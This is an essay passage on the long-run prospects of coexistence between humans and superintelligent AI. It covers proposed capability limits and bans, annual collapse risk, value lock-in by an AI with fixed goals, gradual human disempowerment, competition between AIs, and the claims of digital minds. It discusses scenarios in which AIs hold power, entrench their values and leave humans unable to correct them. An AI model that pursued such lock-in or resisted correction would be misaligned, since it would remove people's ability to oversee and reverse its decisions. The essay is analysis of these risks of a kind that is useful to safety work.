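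In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman write that people's control over the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence's capabilities. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, quotes their two principles. One calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other would let companies pass each new capability threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

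He may be too harsh, since a requirement to prove safety first would stop a company that could not meet it. But much depends on the word "evolving". If "people" means people with their AI assistants, every improvement in the assistants would raise the limit. Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way of measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and language models have been better than humans at that for years. It does not obviously indicate how easily a machine could persuade a legislature.

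The proposal also has to survive competition, which Altman and Brockman praise in the same statement for driving progress. Vinge expected competition to favour the machine with the fewest restraints, and a limit on intelligence is a severe one. OpenAI hopes the industry will share its standards. That might work among a few American companies, but it would fail if one government decided that its rivals were cheating.

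Mowshowitz's preferred option, a ban on superintelligence, has the same weakness, because it would also need every capable company and country to hold back. AI 2040 rejects a very long delay partly because it expects treaties to collapse. One advantage of a ban over the other plans is that people would still be in charge when it failed. If inspectors found a secret data centre, governments could shut it down, whereas people who discovered a flaw in a God would have to ask it to correct itself. People could also refuse to build superintelligence now and reconsider in thirty years, although Alexander's letter to Pinker assumes that a ban would have to last forever.

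### What the public would accept

Several critics argue that ordinary people would never agree to a handover. Williams calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. Her estimate is a personal impression, so it shows only that she met the view often.

The philosopher Émile Torres writes that there are about 8.3 billion people on Earth and that about 8.3 billion of them do not want superintelligence to take over. The second figure is rhetorical, since it includes the supporters of handover. Torres's better argument is that advocates describe a happy world under AI rule without thinking hard about how billions of unwilling people would get there. Torres asks in the essay's title whether the attempt would lead to war. AI 2040 does describe a transition, year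 by year, but most countries in it have little say over the treaty that governs them.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) extends the complaint to Amodei, arguing that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, and that nobody voted for this or would if they had the chance. Nobody voted for the car or the internet either, but voters could regulate cars after seeing their effects, and they might have no such power over a superintelligence. Politicians have begun to notice the issue. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

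All this is suggestive, but no survey with a stated sample appears to have asked people about handover itself. The figures Castro cites concern other things. For instance, 57% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building a data centre in their community, but their reasons might have been noise or electricity bills. A pollster would also have to specify the kind of handover, because someone who would welcome an AI that refused to fire nuclear missiles on a president's whim might be appalled by one that arranged the world as it saw fit.

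## Whether coexistence lasts: growth, drift and lock-in over the long run

People who accept or refuse a handover also decide for those born centuries later, but most of the cases cover much shorter periods. Hanson's age of em might last a year or two, and the main story of AI 2040 stops soon after superintelligence arrives. Banks and the contributors to Orion's Arm describe thousands of years of coexistence, but their societies are fictional and last because the writers decided they would.

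### A small risk over a long time

Suppose that coexistence has a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any year, perhaps because AIs go to war or a guardian's goals change. The chance that it lasts n years is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 years and about 0.005% for 10,000. Cutting the annual risk to 0.01% only postpones the problem, since the chance of survival would still fall to 37% over 10,000 years and about 0.005% over 100,000.

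Coexistence can last only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. The table compares a constant risk with two that start at about the same level. In the third column, the risk in year n is 1 in (1,000 + n), so it halves over the first 1,000 years and takes another 2,000 to halve again.

| Time | Constant risk | Risk that falls slowly | Risk that halves every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 91% | 90% |
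| 1,000 years | 37% | 50% | 82% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 9% | 82% |
| 1 million years | Practically zero | 0.1% | 82% |

If the yearly risk of coexistence ending falls only slowly, coexistence will still end eventually. But if the risk halves every century, the yearly risks add up to only 20% over all time, so coexistence has a good chance of never ending.

Uncertainty about the risk makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, and a constant risk of that size would give less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The actual chance is about 45%, because survival is about 90% likely at the lower risk and very unlikely at the higher one. People who had already coexisted with superintelligence for 1,000 years would almost certainly be facing the lower risk, so they could be fairly confident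 about the next 1,000, provided that nothing important had changed.

Few human institutions have lasted that long. The papacy has, but popes who once governed much of central Italy now govern less than half a square kilometre. Coexistence might also survive in name after people had lost most of what it once gave them.

### How lock-in would lower the risk

Lock-in is the most obvious way to make the risk fall. In one definition from *What is lock-in?*, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel gives a narrower example, in which a single AI with unchanging values makes all the highest-level decisions.

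Human institutions change partly because their founders die and successors interpret the rules differently. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an AI could avoid such drift. It could store its instructions in many places and use error-correcting codes to repair damaged copies. To settle disputes about what its founders meant, it could run an early copy of itself and ask. An AI without strong rivals would also face little risk of a coup.

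The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this idea in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025. His term "lock-in escape velocity" draws on the hope that medicine might one day add more than a year to people's lives every year. Rulers who could not yet hold power forever might hold it long enough to acquire better ways of keeping it. Their yearly risk of losing power would then fall quickly, as in the last column of the table. MacAskill's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* put the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years at more than one in three.

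Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but he considered it one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* later supplied much of the missing detail, but its conclusion still depends on an AI's goals staying fixed while it learns and its surroundings change, which nobody has tested over ten years, let alone a million.

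Lock-in would also preserve mistakes. A guardian that had locked in the views of the British Parliament in 1800 would have protected slavery in the colonies, which Parliament voted to abolish in 1833. We probably have moral blind spots too, perhaps about animals or AIs. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the best possible future is a narrow target that people would have to aim at deliberately. If he is right, an arrangement that becomes permanent early will almost certainly miss it.

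One remedy is to give important laws an expiry date. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who held that "no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law" and wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. MacAskill suggests that a law might also lapse after a certain amount of computation, which makes sense if fast minds can do centuries of thinking in one calendar year. His modern example is Intelsat, a multinational project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms made countries other than the United States more willing to join.

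But the members of Intelsat still had their own governments, engineers and money when the interim agreements ended. If an AI's mandate expired when people could no longer feed themselves without it, they would have to renew it on almost any terms. An expiry date therefore works only if people keep some ability to manage without the AI, and Lo and Zhao's model suggests they will tend to give that ability up. It might be wiser to make only a few protections permanent, such as a ban on killing or expelling weaker minds, and leave everything else open to revision. People would still need an enforcer they could trust forever, but fewer of their mistakes would be permanent.

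### Institutions that stop needing people

Even without a collapse, people may gradually lose the benefits of the arrangement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run them, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed them. This argument extends Butler's idea of dependence from machines to institutions.

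In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she has earned money and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid. If AIs did all the work, including hers, she would have no wages to spend, and businesses would have less reason to care what she wanted.

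States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They extended schooling and the vote partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing recruits. Soldiers could also refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have even less reason to listen, and it might detect a protest before anyone had gathered.

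Culture has also depended on people. An idea that ruined the communities that believed it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. AIs that write and repeat ideas to one another could preserve such an idea even after it had ruined every human community that adopted it.

None of these changes requires an AI that wants power. Companies and governments only have to choose whatever works better, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues add that repairing one system can weaken another. If wages disappear, the state could pay everyone an income, as it does in AI 2040, but people would then come to depend on the state at the same time as it stopped depending on them.

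Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people may be richer than ever while their influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal within the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy or food because AIs can pay more. The first could lead to the second without anyone intending it.

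The process could start well before AIs work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. A team whose work reflects human values less well may still win if it is more efficient. Important work could then drift away from what people value while humans are still nominally doing it.

### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to become extremely powerful while everyone else loses influence, and he thinks most of the danger lies there. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the AIs. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to their running costs, and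 governments could tax whatever was left.

Davidson asks how that small group would then lose power too. If developers had solved alignment (making AIs do what people intend), the group's AI advisers could warn its members that they were about to lose control. A few dozen people could probably reach an agreement to prevent it. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

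His argument makes it less likely that every human would be disempowered, but it is little comfort to anyone outside the group. Owning property or holding office also doesn't guarantee power for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocrats, who were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King doesn't set taxes. But British kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

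The sociological objection is that people rarely drift into disaster without resisting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include many feedbacks that make the problem worse and hardly any that slow it down. People form movements, start conflicts and change their minds about a technology. They also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before superintelligence arrives.

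He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But a movement is strongest while its members can withhold something that others need, such as work or taxes. Davidson's suggestion that people could deal with these problems as they appear also depends on their still having that leverage. In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec imagines how people might act too late. An AI might let them go on making the decisions that mattered least to it, then slowly reduce their number. Or people might give up some control voluntarily and suddenly find that the change had become compulsory and permanent.

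*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as having permanently lost power only if they lack real influence and have lost every realistic means of regaining it. By this test, voters who always follow an AI's advice have not yet permanently lost power if they could still switch the AI off and run the country themselves. Deciding how much influence is enough, and whose influence counts, is partly a moral judgement.

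### When good values are a disadvantage

Loyal AIs might solve part of this problem. A person who could no longer compete might own an AI that could. It would defend her property, earn money and spend it on what she cared about. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks whether her values would still lose.

A kind AI may be able to keep up with a rival that only wants paperclips by copying everything the rival does to gain resources, then spending them differently at the end. Carlsmith, a philosopher, calls the idea that this works the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from Paul Christiano. The assumption fails if some values make winning easier. His main example is a mind that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he compares to a locust. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even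 the paperclip maker would find that wasteful, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips.

The kind AI and the paperclip maker could agree not to burn galaxies because both would gain, but nobody can make that bargain with a locust, since burning galaxies is part of what it wants. Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. A kind mind may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, and it may have to protect fragile human bodies that an enemy can threaten. If a group of AIs shelters people on a planet, for instance, its rivals know where to attack.

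How much this matters depends partly on facts about space warfare that nobody knows. If defenders have a large advantage, a peaceful society can hold its territory against any number of locusts. Carlsmith also admits that a world of locusts might have more value than their name suggests, because they would need to be intelligent and consciousness might come with intelligence. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

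Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts. Somebody would have to enforce that ban everywhere, for as long as locusts remained possible, which brings back much of the danger of lock-in. With too little enforcement, a society may lose to its worst members, but too much may stop it from learning. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how much is right, but his argument weakens the case for leaving everything open.

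### A shrinking share

Humans could also become insignificant without anyone taking anything from them. If other minds' wealth grows by 2% a year and human wealth does not grow, the other minds will be 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 400 million, times richer after 1,000 years. Even if humans began with half of everything, they would end with about 2.5 parts in a billion. Much the same would happen if humans earned the same returns as everyone else but spent 2% of their wealth each year while the others spent nothing.

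Growth at that rate could not go on much longer. A civilization that started by using all the sunlight reaching the Earth and increased its use by 2% a year would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,100 years. It would then have to expand to other stars. Even at the speed of light, the volume it could reach grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually much slower than 2% a year. The human share would keep falling for a while, but more and more slowly.

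A smaller share doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people, a tiny fraction of the world's wealth and no army, and its inhabitants are among the richest people on Earth. In the example above, humans own exactly as much after 1,000 years as at the start. For someone who wants a house, a garden and a long life, how much she owns matters far more than how much others own.

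Humans with so small a share would keep it only if the other minds' laws or goodwill protected it, much as Liechtenstein relies on its neighbours to respect its borders. They would also be at a disadvantage when bidding against richer minds for land or trying to influence decisions that affected everyone.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov observes that a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. People with a small allocation could live very well but could never grow into minds as powerful as the strongest superintelligences. After the stars have burned out, they would also run out of resources and have to shrink or die. So a small, secure share is enough for people who want to stay roughly as they are, but much less satisfactory for those who want to keep growing.

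### Room for other minds

Other weaker minds, such as uploads and lesser AIs, would have claims too. They may need resources, and they could far outnumber humans. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what humans might owe them in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021). Without assuming that every AI has feelings, they ask what would follow if some did and if engineers could produce them as easily as they copy a program.

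Digital minds could have very strong claims to resources. A digital mind might live on much less than a human needs, think thousands of times faster and enjoy its life more intensely. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that gets far more well-being than we do from the same resources. Someone who wanted to produce as much well-being as possible would have to give such a mind everything, including what humans need to live. But ignoring billions of these minds because they were not human could be a moral catastrophe.

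Their compromise relies on the great wealth that AI could create. Suppose super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%. Someone who judged outcomes by total well-being would consider this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might consider it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, because they would still be vastly richer than people are today.

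This is a much better offer for humans than the shrinking share above, but it stays better only if the 0.01% is a permanent proportion of the total, which the digital minds might come to resent as their numbers grew. If humans received a fixed amount instead, they would stay comfortable, but their share would shrink as the total grew. The compromise also appeals less to anyone who wants a share of power, since 0.01% of the votes would rarely decide anything.

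Copying could also distort elections, because under one person, one vote, an upload could make a million copies of herself the night before polling day. Counting them all as one voter would stop that, but after fifty years the copies might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each could fairly ask for her own vote. Limiting copying would probably be fairer than limiting the rights of copies that already exist. It would also help the copies, because unlimited copying pushes wages down to the cost of running a copy, as it does for Hanson's ems.

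MacAskill thinks we do not yet know enough to settle what rights AIs should have, and suggests making any early rules temporary. That seems sensible for voting or property rights, but is harder to accept for protection from suffering, because changing the law later would not undo the suffering that had already happened.

### Leaving the group by choice

Some weaker minds might become more intelligent. If enhancement is available and safe, unmodified humans who dislike living under superintelligence could try it. The number of unmodified humans might then shrink until none were left, even if nobody harmed any of them.

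Suppose one in ten unmodified people in each generation chooses enhancement, enhanced people never have unmodified children, and the rest have just enough children to replace themselves. The unmodified population would shrink by only 10% per 25-year generation, but eight billion people would become about 120 million after 1,000 years and five or six after 5,000.

A group can lose members steadily without disappearing. Some young people leave the Amish in every generation, but the Amish keep growing in number because they have large families. Unmodified humans might do the same if they had enough land. The communities that lasted would probably be those that taught their children most firmly to stay, so the humans who remained after 1,000 years might be much more alike than people are now.

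Whether this would be a loss depends on what one values. Someone who freely chooses enhancement and is later glad of it has not been harmed in any ordinary sense. Yet something could still be lost, as it is when a language dies. Parents who raise their children in a more widely spoken language usually have good reasons, but when enough of them do it, nobody is left who can enjoy the old songs as they were meant to be enjoyed. Enhanced people could remember unmodified human life, study it and perhaps return to it for a while, but they might still find it as hard to take seriously as an adult finds a game she loved at four.

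The choice may also be less free than it looks. If every contract, law and job advert were written for enhanced readers, refusing enhancement would be like refusing to learn to read today. The parents in Chiang's story can refuse the treatment for their children because their society still provides for people without it. Keeping the choice free would mean keeping ordinary life comfortable and understandable for people who refuse, even if they were a small minority.

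If Vinge was right that a mind that kept growing might lose touch with the person it had been, and if that is a kind of death, then a group whose members all choose enhancement has partly died out. Enhancing gradually would help, because after each step the person could still decide whether to take the next. But many small changes can add up to a complete replacement.

Nesov's point about resources also limits enhancement as a solution. Those who owned more would enhance themselves further, so letting everyone enhance themselves might only replace one gap between minds with another.

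### Is comfort without power a catastrophe?

Growiec thinks in *The apocalypse is near* that superintelligence is likely to produce either an extremely good future or an extremely bad one. Nesov expects a future that is harder to classify as either. He thinks that on the present path, humanity will probably survive and live very well but permanently lose nearly all of the universe and any say over it.

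He argues that an AI with even a slight regard for people would have little reason to treat them badly. Farm animals suffer because people want meat and eggs from them, but a mature superintelligence would want nothing from humans. Once it had decided to keep them, good medicine and safe homes would take few extra resources, but sharing the universe with them would take many. Lasting disempowerment is therefore the one harm that slight goodwill would not prevent. He adds that weaker minds could still make their own decisions, just as people obey the laws of physics in every detail without feeling that physics makes their choices for them.

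The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, because AIs, unlike physical laws, have aims that could change. One reader also thought the predicted balance was fragile, since humans might die out if AIs valued them slightly less and might share power if AIs valued them slightly more. Nesov's future requires a level of regard between the two, though the range could be wide if keeping humans alive is as easy as he believes.

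Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions can apply even if people are alive and happy. If humanity could have settled billions of galaxies and ends up with a comfortable life in a small part of one, it has lost nearly all of its potential by this standard. Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe humanity's loss of influence as an enormous loss, even if people remain prosperous.

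The definitions differ, however, in whose potential counts. Bostrom's phrase includes AIs, since they also originated on Earth. If the AIs in charge lived rich and happy lives, he could regard the future as a success even if humans had little part in it. Ord might agree, because he uses "humanity" broadly enough to include new kinds of moral agents that we create. If the AIs filled the universe with something worthless, the result would be a catastrophe under both definitions, however well humans lived. Bostrom has described a technologically advanced society with nobody conscious left to enjoy it as a "Disneyland with no children".

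So the answer depends mostly on what the stronger minds do with the rest and whether we accept them as heirs, not on the comfort of the weaker minds. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AIs could be a grave mistake, since humans are selfish and often incompetent. That may be true of particular decisions, but it is a less convincing reason to permanently give up the ability to reverse them.

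It is also odd to use the same word for extinction and a future of long, healthy lives. Most people could easily choose between the two. The shared label makes sense if you measure each future against the best possible one, because both then score close to zero. But it would be a poor guide for a government deciding how much risk of extinction to accept to avoid a comfortable loss of power.

MacAskill's essays give a better reason to care about the difference between a comfortable future and the best one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, will achieve 10% of what it could. The expected result is 8% of the best future. Removing the risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, while doubling what survivors achieve would raise it to 16%. These numbers are only an illustration of how much may still be at stake once survival is likely.

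Nesov would rather avoid the bargain by delaying AGI for a very long time, and he considers 1,000 years a short wait. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses three galaxies, so 1,000 years would lose only about one part in five million of the reachable universe. But a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse would leave only a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 years. Nesov replies that nearly all such risks come from people, and that a world able to agree on so long a pause could probably control those risks too. Such a world would be unusually good at cooperating, but it would have to stay that way for at least forty generations.

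During a long delay, people now alive would also die without the medicine that superintelligence might provide. Nesov mentions cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can restore them, and takes its unpopularity as a sign that few people seriously want to live longer whatever it takes. But someone can badly want to live and still doubt that a frozen brain will ever wake. One of his readers gave almost that reason, and also didn't expect the freezers to keep running through the upheavals ahead.
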